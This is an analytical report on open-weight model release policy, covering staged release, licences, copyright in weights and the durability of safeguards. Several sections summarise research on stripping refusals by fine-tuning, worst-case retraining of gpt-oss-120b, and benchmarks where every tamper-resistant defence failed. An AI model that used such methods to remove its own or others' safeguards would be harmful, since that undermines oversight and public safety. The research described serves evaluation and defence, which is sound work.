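Restricted access helps only if the tests can reveal the harm, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how some tests can miss it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, which might have reassured a developer that ran no other tests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step. CAISI also tested the model only with its built-in refusals intact, so the safeguard results are a lower bound on the help a determined user could get.

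A developer that plans to publish needs to know what people could do after removing those refusals. Thinking Machines tried to find out by retraining versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The company concluded that neither Inkling nor its smaller version, Inkling-Small, was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It published Inkling's weights in July 2026 and held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing that model.

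A hosted stage may also reveal privacy and copyright problems. People can check whether the model discloses their address or reproduces their novel, and the developer can still retrain it before releasing the weights. But filters on the hosted service may hide what the weights contain, so the developer should let some testers query the model without the filters.

Someone must also be able to act on the results in the time available. Finding 2,436 flaws protects users only if maintainers can fix them and users install the fixes. That depends much more on the maintainers' resources than on the quality of the model. A developer could tie the release to progress in fixing the most serious flaws instead of setting a date. If the problem is in the model itself, the developer can correct it during a hosted stage, and a government can intervene, as the US did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

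Releasing a model in stages keeps the decision open only if the developer might still refuse to publish. Before its tests were complete, Z.ai announced a two-week delay, which made the release look like a matter of scheduling. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete, but they don't name a result that would have stopped it. The weights of all three models in the table became public, but this doesn't prove that developers never stop, because a company that only ever offers a model as a hosted service may never describe it as a staged release.

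The framework that Z.ai helped to write sets a stricter standard than two weeks of testing. It divides models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. Yellow-zone models need restrictions such as staged access, and red-zone models should not be released. By this logic, a developer who has completed the stages should still not publish a yellow-zone model unless something has changed to make the risk acceptable, such as longer-lasting safeguards or better defences.

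Thinking Machines likewise says that its stages do not automatically end in the release of the weights. At each step it would take the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model it holds back today might become safe to publish as defences improve. But it has not decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should make it pause. It promises a more detailed framework with "stop conditions", and until it publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether it is following its own rules. Inkling was not a hard test of the proposal, because comparable or stronger models were already available to download.

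That last argument is legitimate, but it becomes less reassuring when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies in turn publish a model slightly more dangerous than the one before. Each can truthfully report that it added little risk, yet the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as comparing each model with its predecessor. If a single company stops at that point, it may gain only the few months a competitor needs to catch up, so a longer delay requires other capable developers to hold back too.

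## What can a licence control once copies are in circulation?

A licence may lead law-abiding companies to avoid certain uses of a model or to install an update. It can't disable a copy, and people who modify a model and publish the result often leave out the original licence terms. Most of the popular open-weight models also have licences that permanently permit almost any use.

### Three kinds of licence

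Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change, share and sell a model released under them. Someone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and any copyright notices, and under Apache 2.0 must also mark the files they changed.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) include a list of forbidden uses. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, Stable Diffusion's original licence, forbids using the model to exploit minors or give medical advice, among other things. Anyone who shares a derivative must write the same prohibitions into their own agreement with the next user.

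Some companies write their own licences. Meta lets most people use Llama 3.1 for free if they follow its use policy, but companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask it for permission. Derivative models must have names that begin with "Llama".

| | Permissive: MIT, Apache 2.0 | Use-restricted: CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Company: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 |
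|---|---|---|---|
| What users may do | Almost anything | Anything outside a list of forbidden uses | Anything the company's terms and use policy allow |
| Can the developer end it? | Apache 2.0 is "irrevocable"; MIT has no clause for ending it | The copyright licence is "irrevocable", subject to its terms | Yes, if the user breaks the terms |
| What someone sharing a derivative must pass on | Licence text and notices | Licence text, notices and the use restrictions | The company's terms, notices and use restrictions |

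Users need to check the licence of each model they download. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that Google released the code for Gemma 2 under Apache 2.0 but the weights under its own terms. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but a non-commercial research licence for the 3-billion-parameter version.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and 15% had no explicit licence.

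Some developers try to add separate restrictions to a permissive licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy on their download pages. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such restrictions because it grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for sharing a copy. Alibaba would therefore struggle to enforce its policy against someone who relied on the licence.

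### What happens when a developer revokes a licence?

A developer that discovers its model is dangerous may want everyone to stop using it. If it released the model under Apache 2.0, it has already promised not to withdraw its permission. The MIT licence contains no such promise, but a company that had built a product on the model could argue that it relied on the permission.

In April 2024 Microsoft released the model WizardLM 2 under Apache 2.0, then quickly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that deletion does not end a licence. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not take back their right to use it.

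Meta can end a user's Llama licence only if the user has broken its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Google's terms for Gemma 2 are similar. Because the Llama licence does not let Meta recall models from users who comply, a hospital that had followed every term could keep using a Llama model after Meta had found a serious flaw in it.

To use the clause, Meta has to learn of a breach, work out who is responsible and notify them. That person then has a legal duty to delete the model, but the file stays on their computer and works as before unless they comply or someone forces them to. Meta would rarely be able to check for a backup. A company has more reason to comply than an anonymous user, because its employees or auditors might notice that it had kept the file.

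California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden marks in the content their systems produce, and to oblige licensees to preserve the system's ability to add them. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A developer that had released its model under Apache 2.0 would find it hard to comply, because it had promised not to revoke the licence. Even if the revocation were valid, the licensee's altered copy would still work.

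Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" licences, which would let a developer require users to install a new version, add restrictions or end all use. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm, treat all users alike and give them time to respond. In one example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movements to prevent workplace accidents, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to comply. People who had shared the model would have to pass on the notice, though Gagnon and colleagues accept that it would be unlikely to reach every user through licence files alone.

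A revocable licence would remove some of the security that attracts people to open weights. A business would have to trust the developer's future decisions, and a government could pressure the developer to revoke the licence. After revocation, users could still run the model, but they would lose their legal right to do so.

### Does the developer own copyright in the weights?

Courts in Munich and London have considered whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. Licences raise the separate question of whether the developer itself holds copyright in the weights. If it does, anyone who copies them needs the developer's permission, which can come with conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the conditions in an open-source software licence were enforceable under copyright law.

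*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights in the United States. American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are also functional, since they determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

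A developer could reply that copyright should protect weights because it protects compiled software, which is also a file of numbers that few people can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. A developer might instead argue that the weights store works it owns, but this would support the claims of authors who are suing AI companies for storing their works.

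American courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and the answer may differ elsewhere. The EU, for example, has a separate right that protects investment in databases, although it is unclear whether this covers weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not protect weights, a developer can't sue for infringement when someone ignores its licence, and must rely on contract law.

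### Does a contract bind someone who never agreed to it?

Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer from the earlier example, requires everyone to accept its terms before downloading its model. A student clicks "I agree", modifies the model and posts it on another site without the terms. A company then downloads the student's version.

Northgate may be able to sue the student for leaving out the terms, but it has no contract with the company. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If Northgate owned copyright in the weights, the company would need a licence even though it had never heard of Northgate. Without copyright, one person who passes on the model without the terms can release everyone who gets it from that person from those terms.

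Northgate's case against the student isn't certain to succeed either. American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and a tick box provides that notice. But US copyright law can override a contract that would create something like copyright where none exists, and appeals courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced a contract that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable telephone database. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another refused to let a lyrics website use its terms to stop Google from copying its transcriptions.

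Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid people to build competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because they restrict copying most directly. A term against impersonating real people is more likely to be enforceable, since it protects something other than the developer's control over copies.

### Who would sue, and would companies comply anyway?

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake is not a party to the agreement that the image's maker broke. The developer would have to pay for the lawsuit and might struggle to prove any loss. Developers that train on text from other companies' websites may also be reluctant to seek a ruling that would strengthen those websites' terms of use.

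As of the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use. People were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, although its licences prohibited this. Meta eventually gave up sending takedown notices over its leaked LLaMA model as copies spread and people contested the notices. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued website operators who had used modified open models to make sexual images, but the suit relied on California's unfair competition law and did not depend on a licence.

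The location of a lawsuit also matters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence sends disputes to California courts. A federal judge there ruled in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) that copyright law overrode a social network's terms against collecting public posts, so Meta could not count on winning. If it did win against someone abroad, it might need a court in that country to enforce the judgment.

Established companies may still comply to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms can still be useful to developers. If a company saw a 5% chance of losing a case that would cost it $10 million, it would have reason to spend up to $500,000 to comply. Putting "Llama" in a model's name costs almost nothing. Large companies also serve the most customers, so their compliance could matter more than that of thousands of hobbyists.

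This is a good reason not to dismiss licences, but it applies mainly when a company loses little by complying. A company whose business depends on a forbidden use could switch to one of the many models under Apache 2.0. There is also little evidence of how companies treat use restrictions in private, and large AI companies are careless about simpler licensing duties even in their public releases. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 leading organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven included both the full licence text and a copyright notice.

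### How do licence terms get lost?

Several studies from 2026 trace licences from one model to the next. In February, Jewitt and colleagues published an audit that looked for licence texts and notices in models and in the software that uses them. A May paper by Xu, Ye and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, followed use restrictions through successive generations of derivatives. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* looked for derivatives that had dropped restrictive terms, and *Don't Trust the Label* traced licences from datasets through models to applications.

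| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause | 4.2% include the full licence text; 3.2% also include a copyright notice |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application | 5.75% of the applications keep the model's copyright notice |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,916 models with use restrictions and 133,812 descendants | The share with visible restrictions halves about every 1.31 generations |
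| *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* | 908,449 models with a known parent or derivative | 13.2% fail to carry on restrictive terms |
| *Don't Trust the Label* | 87,639 chains with known licences throughout | 38% drop at least one type of licence term |

Some of these figures include more than licence breaches. Jewitt and colleagues found applications by searching GitHub, a site for sharing software, for code that loads a particular model. Such code may download the model from Hugging Face only when someone runs it, in which case the application's developer does not distribute the weights and may have no duty to include the notice. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that licences specific to machine learning are kept in only 4.2% of steps from model to application, but an application can often use such a model lawfully without adopting its licence.

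The missing licence texts may also matter less than Jewitt and colleagues fear. They warn that without the text and notices, users could be left with ordinary copyright, which gives them no permission to copy. But users do not need that permission if copyright does not protect weights. A developer that labelled its model "MIT" would also look unreasonable if it sued someone for relying on the label.

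The loss of restrictions is more serious, because later users may never learn that a use is forbidden. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues collected data on 2.1 million models on Hugging Face and checked whether public information was enough to identify the terms that applied to each descendant. After one generation, it was enough for only 38% of descendants. The share was sometimes higher over the next three generations, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven.

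The study calls the seventh generation a "governance horizon", because by then public information is insufficient for at least 80% of models. The 80% threshold is the study's own, and using a single number obscures how much information disappears at the first step. The study also measures what people can find out, not what they must legally do. A restriction may still apply after its text has vanished, or be unenforceable while its text is still visible.

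The loss occurs because modifying a model's weights does not automatically attach the original licence to the new version. The person who uploads a derivative has to restate the terms on its page, and many don't. Licences are easier to trace in ordinary software, since a program usually lists the packages it needs by name and anyone can look up their licences. Xu and colleagues found that licences for Python packages became less restrictive over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. They used a different measure for software, so the comparison is only approximate.

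Hosts could help by requiring every upload to declare its licence terms. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, automatically copying the parent model's licence moved the horizon only when the rule reached at least half of the models with missing information. Many model families had no clear licence at the top to copy. Requiring a declaration worked better, moving the horizon to about 20 generations on average when it reached 75% of the models with missing information. However, the simulation treated a model as restricted if nobody could find any earlier terms, which would give every model a clear label but make some of the labels wrong.

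### Passing on a corrected version

A licence is most useful when the people who hold a model have little reason to resist an update. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and CNIL has suggested similar terms for updates that protect personal data. A business that knows about the update and can install it easily may well do so.

The requirement has not ended demand for old models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with this licence, yet remained popular long after its successors came out. It is debatable whether a successor counts as a new version of the same model. Even willing users may put off the change if they have fine-tuned the old model, because they have to repeat that work on the new one. Developers that choose MIT or Apache 2.0 can only ask users to update.

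### Respecting a copyright settlement

A developer cannot license rights that belong to someone else. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model released under Apache 2.0. Its developer used text from a tool whose licence treats models trained substantially on the tool's output as derivatives. The developer explains that Apache 2.0 covers only its own rights in the weights and does not remove restrictions on the training material. The developer lists that material in a file supplied with the model and is seeking legal advice.

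If a model has memorised a novel, its Apache licence does not protect users from a claim by the novelist. A developer that settles with her could add conditions to the licence for future downloads, but not to the Apache licences that earlier users already hold. The novelist has a stronger position than the developer because her copyright applies even to people who never accepted any terms. The settlement itself therefore has to cover everyone who holds the model.

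### Deterring dangerous use

Licences are least effective against the people who most concern safety regulators. The threat of damages or a claim for breach of contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack. Such a person can also use a derivative that has lost its restrictions or a model that never had any.

Use restrictions have more effect on businesses and on hosts, which can cite a breach as a reason to remove a derivative without waiting for a court. A licence can also forbid harmful uses that the law allows. The US Constitution limits the government's power to ban disinformation, for example, but a developer can forbid it by contract. But developers can also forbid useful things. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a blanket ban on medical diagnosis could do more harm than good if many developers adopted it, and they warn that restrictive terms can discourage honest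 safety research.

They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because a statute also binds people who have never seen the licence. They advise developers to rely less on contracts and more on technical measures, although anyone who holds the weights can try to remove those measures.

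## Which safeguards last after release?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard that developers can currently build into an open-weight model, but someone can still supply the material later. Refusals and filters are much easier to undo. Once the weights are public, the only defences that work against every copy are those outside the model, such as fixing the software it could help someone attack.

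How long a safeguard lasts depends largely on who has to cooperate for it to keep working.

| Where the safeguard acts | Example | Whose cooperation it needs after release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on dangerous biology | Nobody's, although someone can teach the model the subject again |
| Weights | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Nobody's at first, but a downloader can undo the training |
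| Added filters | A second model that screens requests and answers | The user's |
| Hosts and computing providers | Removing a file, or checking who rents chips | The company's |
| Society | Repairing software, or screening DNA orders | That of software makers, their customers and DNA suppliers, but not the model's user |

Users can switch off filters after a model is released, although some, such as hospitals, have good reason to leave them on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) still identifies some value in filters, because they prevent accidents, hinder unskilled users and give companies a ready-made component for their own products.

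### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one trained not to discuss it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed material on areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons.

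They began with a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on those areas, and flagged any training document with at least two of those terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

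The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of these questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version of the test in which the model never saw the four options together. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

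The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject.

| What the researchers did | Filtered models | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model further on unrelated text | Still knew little | Safeguard soon failed |
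| Trained the model further on the missing subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Supplied a passage containing the answer | Answered well | Struggled to answer |
| Combined the last two | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The result for unrelated text may matter just as much in practice, because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm and could otherwise destroy a safeguard without noticing.

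Ten thousand steps is not much training in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, rentable for perhaps $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle for an attacker would be finding good text to train on. The harmless collection of text they used, along with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much effort an attacker would need.

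The filtering did not visibly weaken the models' other abilities. The researchers tested 53 subjects outside biology, along with reading and everyday reasoning. However, the strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and the effects of that on, say, a vaccine researcher's work might not show up in standard tests.

The method failed most clearly when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such a passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is a good answer for single facts but a weaker one for long technical documents, where a model might help a beginner understand what they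 found.

### Does filtering work on larger models and other subjects?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found further support for the method by removing medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared filtering out whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, with filtering out only the medical words and phrases.

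Removing words and phrases worked much better than removing whole documents. It left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for removing whole documents. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. The models filtered by word and phrase scored near chance on medical exam questions and did slightly worse in the related subject of biology, but no worse in other subjects. They could still learn to refuse medical questions.

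The study's results on how long the effect lasts are less encouraging. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after word-level filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had found an advantage of more than ten times for document filtering, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the subject, the models and the method used for comparison. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training.

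Nobody can yet tell from these results how filtering would perform on a leading model. Even gpt-oss-120b has 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. To reduce the biology in gpt-oss-120b's training data, OpenAI cut several datasets by about half, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model without the cut. But halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it, because if a fact appears on 1,000 pages, a model trained on 500 of them can still learn it.

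Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as using abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge.

Hacking is an especially hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through practice, which no filter on its training text would have prevented.

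### Would filtering protect Ana and Ben?

In the earlier example, Northgate's model had memorised Ana's address and Ben's novel, and had also learned about weapons. Removing data before training could help with all three, and in some ways it works better for the address and the novel than for the weapons knowledge.

An attacker can restore a model's knowledge of biology by training it on text he doesn't fully understand, and the model may then explain the text to him. But nobody can train Ana's address or Ben's novel back into a model without already having a copy. Supplying the information at the time of use is also less of a problem for Ben, because a model can repeat a chapter that a user pastes in even if its weights contain no copy.

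Northgate could search its data for the text of Ben's book and remove every copy it found. There is indirect evidence that this would work, since Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing from books published after a model's training had ended. Quotations in reviews would remain, but they are usually short. Filtering would not excuse any unlawful copying Northgate had already done to assemble its data.

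Ana is harder to protect because Northgate can't know before training who will later ask for erasure, so it would have to remove everyone's addresses and telephone numbers. Discarding every document that mentions a private individual would leave too little text, so the word-level method, which would delete the address and keep the page, looks more suitable. But not all facts about people follow a pattern. "The nurse who moved into the old mill" may identify Ana to anyone in her village. Neither filtering study tested names or novels, so we can only infer from the results in biology and medicine how well the method would work for privacy and copyright.

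### Can developers make refusals stick?

People can remove the refusals built into an open-weight model, often cheaply and with little damage to its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training aims to make this much harder, ideally about as hard as training a new model. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal too burdensome for most people. A safeguard also can't make harmful help harder to get than it already is from other sources, such as another open model.

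By this standard, the methods available in 2026 mostly fail. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had given extra defences. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind of modification.

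Earlier reports sounded more hopeful because their tests were narrower. A defence can withstand the attack its developers had in mind and fail against a slightly different one. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of retraining steps, but in other researchers' tests the best withstood several hundred. In their own main tests, Hossain and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion weights and measured whether a model refused, not whether it knew the answer, so their results don't contradict the findings on filtering.

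Weak safeguards on open models can also put closed models at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to examine directly.

Researchers are also trying to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the published version. Another approach is to encrypt the weights so that they run only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues report that the first approach has worked only at small scale and that nobody has demonstrated the second on a leading model.

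### Testing the worst version before release

Developers can't prevent every modification of a released model, but they can investigate before release how bad the results might be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could retrain the model but not build one like it. Acting as this attacker, they produced versions of the model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

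The team wanted to know how capable the retrained model was in absolute terms and whether it exceeded what people could already get. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

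Ordinary testing can miss capabilities that a model's refusals hide. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the first version would not have discovered this capability.

The retrained model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, though usually by a small margin. The extra training made little difference in hacking, where the model stayed behind o3. No model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

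OpenAI reports that its internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They thought it might add a little to what people could already do in biology, but would not advance it substantially.

The team did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the team's training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Methods improve after a release while the published weights stay the same, so a test in August 2025 can't establish the most that someone will be able to do with the model in 2027. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although outsiders ran some of the tests and commented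 on the work.

Even so, few developers do as much. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four approaches for open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release. They warn that if evaluators test only the released version, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in tests but fail afterwards.

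The practice has since spread a little, for example to Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a multilingual open model, describes how its developers made a no-refusal version of every release candidate and gave outside evaluators access to it. Under their stated rule, a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release. Early outside access is valuable because findings made after publication come too late to affect the release.

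These tests are expensive, and no developer can try every possible modification. A small company with a modest model may reasonably do much less testing than OpenAI did. But a developer that does no testing of this kind doesn't know what others could make its model do after release.

### Corrected versions and traced derivatives

If a developer discovers a problem after release, it can publish a corrected model and stop offering the old one. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that this can slow the old model's spread and make it obsolete sooner. People who don't care about the flaw may still switch if the new model is also better in other ways.

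However, nobody has to install a corrected version, and there is little evidence of how many people do. Neither the institute nor Tse and colleagues give figures, and the continued popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that people can be slow to switch.

Warning the makers of derivatives requires knowing which models are derivatives. CNIL's tool depends largely on what uploaders declare, but researchers are developing methods that work from the model itself. Some methods compare a model's weights with those of known models to infer which models it was derived from. Others hide a mark in the original model that should survive later changes. People can defeat both kinds with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute compares them to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which remain useful even though careful criminals wear gloves. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting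 hosts to build these methods into their sites.

Accuracy will matter a great deal at that scale. Suppose Northgate's model has 400 undeclared derivatives among two million models on a site, and a tool finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 20,400 models, and only one in 51 of those would descend from Northgate's. That might be accurate enough for choosing which models to examine, but not for deleting them automatically. Tracing also identifies a model, not the person using it, and the institute offers no evidence yet that tracing has reduced harm.

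### What hosts and computing providers could check

Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main points of control after release. They suggest that such companies check who their customers are and monitor how people use the models. Hosts can reduce access by deleting files, as the Civitai bans showed, though copies tend to survive elsewhere. The framework cites no measurement of how much misuse identity checks prevent.

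A law could place similar duties on companies that rent out chips, such as verifying customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious work. How much this would catch depends on the size of the job. The hypothetical attacker in OpenAI's study has $1 million to spend, which would buy 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That order is large enough that a law could reasonably require the provider to know who placed it.

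Retraining a small model takes little computing power. Each attempt to restore knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours, roughly one sixty-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. A reporting threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss a job of that size. A lower threshold would cover thousands of students and start-ups, and the provider would still have to work out what each was training a model to do.

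Few people can run or retrain the largest models on their own machines, so duties on computing providers are most promising for those models. But these duties would require providers to inspect customers' work more closely than many hospitals or law firms would accept.

### Defences that work against every copy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for society to become more resilient to their risks. Resilience measures protect the target of an attack, so they don't depend on which model the attacker uses, where the copy came from or whether its safeguards are intact.

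Software repair is the clearest example of a safeguard that lasts after release. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, no copy of GLM-5.3 can exploit that flaw on their machines. AI can also help find flaws sooner, as Z.ai and Anthropic's partners showed, though their counts of flaws don't measure how many attacks this prevented.

A fix can even help attackers until users install it. Many projects publish their code, so anyone can see a fix before it reaches users and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, before users had received the updates. Writing fixes faster therefore isn't enough, and developers also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Fast installation is difficult for hospital equipment or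 factory machines that can't restart whenever an update arrives.

Screening DNA orders is one safeguard against biological weapons that can still work after a model's weights are released. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. An attacker who has obtained a design from an AI model may still need such a company to make part of it.

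Some evidence suggests that screening can keep up with AI, at least in tests. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways that some screening software missed. After updates, the software caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study measured how well the software recognised sequences on a computer, not how many attacks screening prevents. Screening also fails if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't do it, so Tse and colleagues have good reason to list mandatory checks, not just voluntary ones, among the measures that would make society more resilient.

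## How should irreversibility weigh in the decision to release?

Irreversibility gives a developer a reason to wait before publishing a model's weights, but only if the developer might learn something in the meantime that would change its decision. The reason is weak if money can compensate for the possible harm, as it often can for copyright infringement. It is stronger for personal data, and strongest for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people.

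### The price of giving up a choice

Economists first worked out this reasoning for forests and roads. Someone who clears an old forest for farmland can't restore it if biologists later find that it contained something valuable, but someone who keeps it can still clear it next year. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, separately, Claude Henry (1974) showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this difference. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

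Keeping a choice open until more is known has a value that economists call option value or, more exactly, quasi-option value. An irreversible choice has to bring enough extra benefit to make up for losing that value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting brings new information.

### A worked example

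Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer from earlier, has a new model and two periods in which to offer it. Hosted access brings society 6 units of benefit per period. Open release brings 10, because more people can use and adapt the model. The open model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of *H* in the second period. Hosted access never causes this loss. Northgate finds out whether the model is dangerous at the end of the first period.

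If Northgate releases the weights now, the expected result is

10 + 10 − 0.1*H* = 20 − 0.1*H*.

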